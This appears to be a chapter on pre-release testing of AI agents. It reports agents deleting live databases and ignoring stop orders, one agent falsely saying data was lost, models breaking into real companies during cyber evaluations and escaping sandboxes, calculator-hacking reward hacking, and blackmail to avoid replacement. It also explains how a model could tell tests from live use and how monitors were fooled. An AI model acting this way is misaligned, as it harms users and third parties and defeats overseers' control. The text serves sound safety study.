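Their measurements also show how little a single run reveals. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took its single most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. For one request to another model, the most effective of 25 innocent rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. If invoice processing fails in similar ways, testing one example of each type of invoice isn't enough.

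Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to accurately predict the worst cases among new queries. This was an easier test than the one by Jones and colleagues, because the new set was only a little more than twice the size of the old one, and a random split would usually put rewordings of the same request in both. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internal workings, and they tried it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the unsafe version, and concentrate on half-finished answers that seem to be heading toward the rare failure.

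### Replaying live conversations

Extrapolation starts with a behavior that someone already knows to look for. A developer also wants to know about behaviors that no one has thought of, and how often ordinary users will encounter them. **Deployment simulation** addresses this by having a new model answer recorded live conversations before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it in five steps:

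1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model. Cut each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for identifying each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
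5. After release, count the same things in live conversations and compare.

The invoice company would do this by giving a new version of its agent the invoices and emails that the current version has already handled. It couldn't do this for its first release, because only clerks would have done the work until then. The clerks' records would include the invoices, but not suppliers' replies to an agent's questions.

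The study covered four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and used about 1.3 million conversations from ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. About half were types of forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

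OpenAI publicly filed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release. After release, it improved its simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The new forecasts were therefore blind, but not made entirely before release. The team analyzed the earlier releases in hindsight.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment simulation was better than OpenAI's older tests at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common in live use. The older tests use difficult conversations in which previous models had misbehaved, and they cover only forbidden content. Among the cases that both methods covered, and in which the live rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time and the older tests 54 percent.

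These percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the older tests 7. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those questions, so the tests couldn't show a change in either direction. The simulation's lead narrows when smaller changes are included, with 20 of 27 cases right compared with 16 for the older tests.

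Williams and colleagues also compared predicted and actual rates across three releases and 20 categories, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

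The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's live replies, the rates for different kinds ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000. A forecaster who repeated the previous model's rates would also get a high correlation. On the published figures for GPT-5.4, that "no change" forecast has a correlation of about 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation.

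The researchers had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall than the "no change" forecast. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The average had at first appeared slightly better, until the team found a copying error in one of the previous model's rates. The simulation did better where forecasts matter more. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

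The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Previous model, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. For invented facts, the simulation predicted a large improvement, but the problem got somewhat worse.

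### The miss on calculator hacking

**Calculator hacking** is OpenAI's name for a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for information. OpenAI believes the model learned this as a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

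The method's record on this behavior is mixed. The researchers' automatic search found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. But the researchers know of no other significant new kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT during the period, so this is the only test of whether the search works, and calculator hacking was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The live rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. In 10 million replies, that would mean 3,520 cases instead of 170. The forecast also implied that the problem had nearly disappeared since the previous model, when it had tripled. Anyone using the forecast to decide whether to delay the release would have dismissed the problem. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far people can rely on the method in its current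 form.

To find the cause of the errors, they ran GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in live use, so any remaining difference in rates had to come from the test environment or from chance. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users' conversations with its replies to the previous model's, which isolated the effect of changes in what people asked. The largest errors came mostly from the environment. They estimated that with a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

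The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating the test replies with different software from the live service's, and they have since corrected this. Tools are a harder problem because a web search today doesn't return what it returned last month, and calculator hacking depends on how a model uses its browser. In the Anthropic faults of 2025, changes outside the model also altered its answers.

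Changes in what users asked mattered less, which is surprising because distribution shift often makes tests unreliable. But the four releases were all similar models, so the result may not hold for a product that people start using in a new way. Rates of misbehavior often varied more within the life of a single model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

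### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

Replayed conversations should cause less evaluation awareness than conventional tests, because real people wrote them. Williams and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from live use or a test. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also classified as tests 5.4 percent of live conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones.

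They also checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it was considering whether it was being tested. In two groups of tests designed to provoke misbehavior, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might be checking or grading it in 62 and 76 percent of cases, compared with 0.12 percent in live use. It explicitly mentioned being in a safety test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of those test cases, compared with 0.018 percent in live use. On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates.

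This is probably the method's clearest advantage over older tests, and it matters more as models get better at recognizing tests. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported in September 2026 on tests of GPT-6 Astra by the safety research group Apollo. Apollo said the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, because it so often recognized that it was being tested. Apollo was discussing its own tests, not replayed conversations.

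Forecasts made by replaying conversations still depend on an automatic checker, which reads the model's reasoning to decide, for example, whether the model knew that a "fact" was invented. According to Transformer, Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. If a model's reasoning reveals less of its intentions, the checker may miss some dishonesty both before and after release. The forecast could then match the live figure even though both are too low.

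### From single replies to agents

The main study is only indirect evidence about an agent like the one that pays invoices. It excluded business customers, developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, and users of OpenAI's Codex coding agent. It also excluded every conversation with an attached file, which is how most invoices arrive. The study regenerated only one reply in each conversation. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of chat, but an agent's mistake at one step can change everything it does afterward.

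An error rate that seems minor for single replies can also become important for an agent that takes many steps. If an agent misbehaved independently at each step at the rate forecast for calculator hacking, it would do so at least once in about 0.3 percent of 200-step tasks. At the rate OpenAI observed, it would do so in about 7 percent. Real steps aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

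Williams and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a separate experiment, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other systems. They couldn't let an unreleased model work on the live systems, because it might do the damage they were trying to predict, so they had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' replies.

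They gave the model simulating the tools the original record of the work, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool replies, and read-only access to some live services. They then showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated version of the same turn and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without these aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

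This is promising, but the judge and the simulated tools relied on the same model, so they may have shared blind spots. The researchers also used only records for which they had the complete code. More direct evidence came from running GPT-5.4 on its own past work, where the simulated rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones. Williams and colleagues also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they don't compare those forecasts with what GPT-5.5 did in live use.

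Outside researchers don't have companies' private records, and their forecasts have larger errors. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations that people had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is surprisingly good for conversations more than two years old. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, so the data include very little that resembles a long task.

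OpenAI now publishes these forecasts for new models. In a section on forbidden content in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from the main new model will break the company's harassment rules. When OpenAI simulated the previous model's release using that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. This error reflects how realistic the simulation is and doesn't include errors from changes in what users ask. OpenAI couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much that the figures were no longer comparable. Separate tests of coding agents found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, although it still did so rarely.

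Simulations can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct for this, much as Angell and colleagues did with answers. Even that wouldn't help with a failure that arises only when users get a new tool, because it doesn't appear in the old conversations. By the rule of three, if the invoice company replayed a whole month of 100,000 invoices and found no wrong payments, the true rate could still be 3 a month.

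A company can also use simulation only to choose what to try next. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe this approach at Nubank, a digital bank whose customer service agent answers questions about bank cards in Brazil. They simulated both the customers and the tools' replies. For each of four versions of the agent, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones, and the versions' failure scores in simulation were highly correlated with their scores in real conversations. Four versions are too few to establish much, and the simulation didn't include the bank's real systems, so it couldn't reveal faults in them.

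Nubank used the results to decide which versions to test live. After more than 16,000 simulated conversations with different models and settings, it picked a model to replace the one behind its agent. In a live A/B test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in customer satisfaction. Nubank had used simulation to screen out weaker candidates before customers encountered them, but it still relied on the live test to find out whether the chosen model was better.

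## Agents that confused test systems with live ones, 2025 and 2026

Nubank could run thousands of simulated conversations safely because the agent's tools had no connection to the bank's real systems. Every stage before live use depends on this kind of separation. When it failed in 2025 and 2026, agents working on development or staging systems destroyed live data, and agents whose testers had told them they were in a simulation broke into real companies' computers.

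### What separates a test system from a live one

A live database and a test copy of it accept the same commands and may hold similar records, so an agent connected to one of them often has little evidence of which one it is using. The team separates the two systems when it sets them up. It can give each system its own **credentials**, the passwords or tokens that a program sends to prove it has permission to act, put the test machines on a network with no route to the live ones, and keep test data in a separate database. It also gives the systems different names or addresses, usually in a setting that a program reads when it starts.

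A setting can direct a program to a test system, but it doesn't block access to the live one. Suppose the invoice company's payment tool reads the bank's address from a setting called BANK_URL. The setting holds the address of the bank's test service in staging and the real bank's address in production, so the team can test exactly the program it will release. But if someone copies the live address into staging, a test can send real money. Separate credentials would prevent this, because the real bank would reject the staging password.

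Agents are harder than scripts to keep inside a test system. A script uses the address and password that its author chose, and if they don't work, it usually stops with an error. An agent may treat the error as a problem to solve and search nearby files for a password that works. A live credential that someone left on a staging machine years ago may therefore do no harm until an agent starts working there.

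### Replit's shared database, July 2025

Replit is a service whose AI agent builds and runs programs from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

No barrier kept the agent out of the live data, because Replit apps then used the same database for development and live use. SaaStr's team had never imagined this. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated it to the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and Replit had no way to enforce it.

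The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. In a test database, an empty result is harmless, and wiping the tables to start again is routine. The agent may have treated this database the same way, but its explanation is weak evidence because models write such explanations afterward, when asked. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. Gizmodo (2025) reported that he eventually retrieved the database himself. SaaStr attributes the agent's false claim partly to its lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups.

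Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a statement carried by NDTV that an agent in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". Within days the company was testing separate databases for development and production, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now change the development database but can only read the production one, through a copy. Both databases still use a setting named DATABASE_URL, whose value depends on where the program is running. A developer working on the development database may also see another setting with the value "production", because that setting describes Replit's platform and not the app.

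The agent can still affect production indirectly. When a developer publishes a new version, Replit applies the development database's structural changes, such as deleted columns, to the live one. It flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a copy and waits for approval. If the developer overlooks a request to confirm that a column was only renamed, the data in it is lost. Copies of some older apps also kept the original's database address, so two apps could share live data. Replit shut those shared databases down in June 2026.

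### The token at PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. It had separate staging and production environments and kept its data with a hosting provider called Railway. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that the founder, Jer Crane, wrote before anyone had recovered the data.

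The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the programming tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging. When a credential didn't match, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is Railway's unit of storage. It found the token it needed for this in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes, including the one that held the live database.

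When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and it acknowledged a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. If this explanation is accurate, the agent knew it was working in staging but was wrong about what its actions could affect.

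Crane and Railway disagree about why a token meant for web addresses could delete a company's production data. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account and that nothing had warned him of this. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company offered narrower tokens, some limited to one project or environment, but that this one had access to the whole account. He conceded that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

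Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. But its API deleted volumes immediately, and the agent used the API. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API too.

Crane believed for more than a day that he had lost three months of data, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. Customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane helped the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered everything, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

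### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database, July 2026

In the July 2026 case, the agent already had permission to use the live database. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The most detailed report is Alexander Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), whose Russian headline quotes the agent taking the blame.

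The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a list of every change to a database's structure. To check the list, Prisma can rebuild the structure in a disposable **shadow database**, which it empties first. The agent ran this check but gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma wiped all 22 live tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then began to rebuild the tables from an outdated list that was missing two of them.

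The published accounts show that the agent supplied the wrong address, but not whether it mistook the live database for a disposable one or misunderstood what the command would do. The agent stopped within minutes, checked the damage and told the developer what it had done. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups. Prisma has since announced that its next version has no shadow database or reset command.

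These three cases can't show how often agents make such mistakes, because people tend to write about an agent only when it does something dramatic. But they show that the separation between test and live systems can fail even when nobody intends the agent to touch live data. Limits on the agents' permissions would have prevented all three deletions, whether or not the agents mistook live systems for test ones.

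### Simulations connected to the real internet

The reverse mistake is to treat a live system as a test. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96 percent chance of missing all six. Four of the six were repeats of the same exercise, which made the failures even easier to miss. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had overlooked. A wider search of about 481 million records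 found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic used environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, and ran the models without the cybersecurity safeguards that it adds for customers. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't list the systems the model was allowed to attack.

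- **Claude Opus 4.7** couldn't find the flag on its intended target, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and took and altered users' data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
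- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after recognizing that the company was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It tried seven more times during the run, and along the way it broke into a system belonging to an outside party.

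Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The models had been instructed to attack and falsely told that nothing they could reach was real, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had examined by then, had stopped on its own.

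In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew part of this explanation. The company still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence however let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

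The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it took the year shown by the systems, 2026, as proof of staging. Researchers later showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run individually, without the history. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion following only 1 percent of its actions.

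The researchers also returned to points in the run, edited what the model could see and let it continue. At one of these points, stronger signs that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent. The share in which it took the harmful step stayed at about 45 percent. This is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake, because a model that stopped only for real targets should have become more careful as the evidence grew. An explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet did stop the model from publishing the package there, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated route instead.

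A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90 percent of runs when the reminder came last in the context, and in 40 percent when three steps of the model's own work followed it. The reminder seemed to have less effect the longer the model had been following a plan.

The internal research model's decision to stop also proved less reassuring than it had seemed. When the researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognized a real company, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of replays. But when it had a clear way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of finding that its target was gone. Opus 4.7 responded mainly to whether it had permission. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it touched that system from about 69 to 23 percent, and most of those runs only involved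 reading.

Such replays start in the middle of a run that has already gone wrong, another model invents many of the tool results, and a third model grades the outcome. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. When it examined Mythos 5's internal activity, it found only weak signs of unstated doubts. The company found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempts to evade oversight.

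One possible cause is training. Many training exercises take place on imitation websites, where a model is right to conclude that nothing is real, so it may learn to assume this whenever it is unsure. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practiced on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The other was trained without those exercises and with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. In tests before release, the second version behaved slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving those exercises out a mistake. As with OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025, people's preference for a version outweighed weak evidence of a problem in the tests.

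### Repeating the exercise in a simulation

Apart from that small difference, tests before release had given no warning. Anthropic acknowledged that its checks hadn't revealed misbehavior this severe, and that it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. It has since built one. An automated auditor, also a language model, creates an imitation internet and an exercise that the model being tested can solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Severely harmful actions include breaking into an outside system, planting a harmful package or deceiving a person.

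A separate set of tests used ordinary programming tasks that a model couldn't finish without trying to escape its sandbox. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
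| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures. But they improved on the older models only at staying in the sandbox. In the exercise, their rates of harmful action were higher than that of Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. Mythos 5 looks unusually bad in a group that otherwise shows no clear trend.

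The percentages also don't estimate what would happen in live use, because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behavior and nobody knows how often customers give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits. Anthropic's main caveat is that the replication was a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's output had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. In about three quarters of these runs for Mythos 5, the output described the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, the model treated the computers as real but the people it met as bots or actors.

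A model that correctly recognizes a fake company and attacks it produces the same record as one that would also attack a real company after wrongly reasoning that it was fake. The incidents showed that Mythos 5 could attack a real company this way. The replication can't show whether Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would do the same.

A model's reasoning can also mislead the software that supervises it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because it also treated the model's repeated statements that nothing was real as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

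### Why a test can never be quite like live use

Anthropic couldn't have solved this problem by making the replication real, because the model might then have harmed real companies again. Some safety researchers consider this a basic limit on testing and call it the **safe-to-dangerous shift**. They argue that a team testing before release whether a model will do serious harm doesn't yet trust it, so the test must prevent that harm. But in live use the model is only useful if its actions have real effects, and some of those could be harmful. This difference remains however realistic the test is in other ways, and a capable enough model could in principle look for it.

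Even if the model couldn't always tell a test from live use, it could behave well whenever it was in doubt and misbehave only when it saw something that no test could contain. In the invoice company's staging environment, for example, the bank's test service can confirm a payment, but no supplier will write two weeks later to say that the money has arrived. An agent that waited for such a message before diverting a payment would pass every test in staging.

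Testers also can't easily measure how well a model distinguishes tests from live use. To learn whether it behaves differently in live use, they need records of its live use, which they can get only by releasing it. They could simulate a test and a release and see whether the model tells them apart, but both simulations have to be safe, so a clever model could correctly classify both as tests.

One reply is that current models have limited abilities, so testers may be able to set an upper bound on what they notice. Testers could create a pretend test and a pretend release, with more clues to tell them apart than they think exist between a real test and a real release. If the model still can't tell the pretend pair apart, it presumably can't tell the real pair apart. But a single overlooked clue in the real pair can make this conclusion wrong. For instance, if every test shows this year's date,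 a model still in use next year could tell from the date alone that it isn't being tested. Researchers have also proposed having people look for such clues, which could set a bound for models of roughly human ability.

Some evidence suggests that current models have a limited ability to tell tests from live systems. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a model classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did live ones. Anthropic's internal research model used roughly 50,000 tokens investigating whether its internet connection was real and got the answer wrong, as it did in 75 percent of replays. The evidence from Mythos 5 is more ambiguous, because fresh copies of the model interpreted most of the clues correctly. It could recognize a live system but mostly didn't do so during the run.

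Older results suggest that a model's conclusion about whether its situation is real can greatly affect its behavior. In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, working for a fictional company, could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers asked the model to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was in a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so something else may have influenced both the statement and the choice.

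Opus 4 behaved worse when it said the situation was real, while the models in the 2026 replication did serious harm only when they said at least part of it was fake. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model behave either better or worse in tests than in live use, and a team can't correct for this without knowing which is true of its model.

The argument also oversimplifies most releases by treating a setting as either safe or dangerous. A canary release is in between, since the invoice agent's payments are real but there are only 1,000 of them. This gives the team some evidence from live use while limiting the possible harm. But clues that a system is live build up over time. An agent that can see six months of suppliers' replies has much better evidence of whether it is live than one on its first day, and a month-long canary ends before most of those replies arrive.

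## Long contexts and lost instructions, 2026

A long run also fills an agent's context window. When the window is nearly full, most harnesses use **compaction**, which replaces the agent's earlier history with a short summary. The summary may leave out a **standing instruction**, a rule about how a task may be done that applies throughout. The agent then continues the task without the rule. A short trial never fills the window, so it can't show whether this will happen.

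### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In early 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and could manage her email. She began with what she called a toy inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply in which she said the setup had worked there for weeks.

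Yue then used the agent on her real inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts of February 23, including a screenshot of the exchange. The agent labeled one of its commands a "nuclear option" for trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, the last time in capital letters, but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

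Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central puts the loss at hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Her explanation is plausible, and researchers later reproduced the effect, but the published accounts don't include the summary the agent was working from. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its commands, or the agent may have received them and continued anyway.

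### Why a small inbox couldn't reveal the problem

Fortune (2026) described the case as a pilot on a small list of emails, followed by release on the whole inbox. Yue's posts don't give the size of either inbox, but an example shows why size matters. Suppose the toy inbox has 40 emails and the real one has 3,000, each 500 tokens long. The model's context window holds 128,000 tokens, and the harness compacts the context when the window is 80 percent full.

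Compaction starts at 0.80 × 128,000 = 102,400 tokens

Toy inbox: 40 × 500 = 20,000 tokens

Real inbox: 3,000 × 500 = 1,500,000 tokens

The agent could go through the toy inbox every day for a year, starting fresh each time, without ever compacting. In the real inbox, it would first compact after about 200 emails, and would do so about 14 times in all. Even a long, perfect record on the toy inbox therefore provides no evidence about what happens after compaction. The Patriot battery's 8-hour trials had the same weakness. The agent could also fail without any distribution shift in the emails, even if all 3,000 were exactly like the 40 it had already handled.

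The invoice company could miss the problem even with a live canary. Suppose each invoice adds 2,000 tokens to the context, including lookups and the agent's replies, and someone restarts the agent every morning. The canary's 50 invoices a day come to 100,000 tokens, just short of the limit. At full volume, ten agents handling 500 invoices a day each would each accumulate a million tokens and compact about nine times. If the company tells the agent each morning to ask a clerk before paying more than $10,000, the canary tests that rule only while the original instruction is still in the context.

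*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how compaction usually works. The harness tracks the token count and typically acts when the context window is 90 to 95 percent full. It prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarize the work so far, then starts a fresh context with the summary and an instruction to continue.

Compaction can delete an instruction from an agent's context. In dilution, the instruction stays in context, but the agent may follow it less reliably as other text accumulates. Restating a rule may help with either problem, but protecting it from the summarizer only helps with deletion.

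### Dilution

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) measured dilution in 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, the model helped engineers investigate a failure on a website in a scripted session. Early in the session, it read a policy file with eight rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns of conversation, the model had to write a long report, which gave it many opportunities to break the rules. The harness never compacted the conversation, and contexts peaked at about 35,000 tokens.

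Mistral Large 3 had the largest fall. It complied with the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at turn 5, 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25. It included the incident number every time and met the other two requirements in at least 93 percent of trials. A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would have thought the model was following its instructions. The invoice company could make the same mistake if it checked whether the agent logged every order number but not whether the agent paid unapproved invoices.

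The contrast between requirements and prohibitions is less general than the paper's title suggests. Gamage had per-rule results for only four models. Gemma 4 broke a rule in just 2 of 363 trials, while Qwen 3.5 often failed to end its replies with a required phrase, even at turn 5. Mistral mostly obeyed three of its five prohibitions, including the ban on the word "however". Compliance with the prohibitions fell mainly for the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral, the ban on code blocks. Models tend to use both formats in technical reports.

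All eight rules concerned formatting, which a program can check without another model's judgment. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never reveal a password", but hasn't tested whether the second weakens in the same way. Models are also trained against revealing passwords, but probably not against using bullet points.

The model's own replies may explain part of the decline. Each reply with an incident number gives the model an example to copy, but a reply without bullet points gives it no obvious example. Once the model has used bullet points, it can copy those too. Gamage couldn't separate the effect of earlier replies from the effect of a longer context. If the same thing happens with actions, an agent that pays one invoice without approval may become more likely to do so again.

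### Deletion

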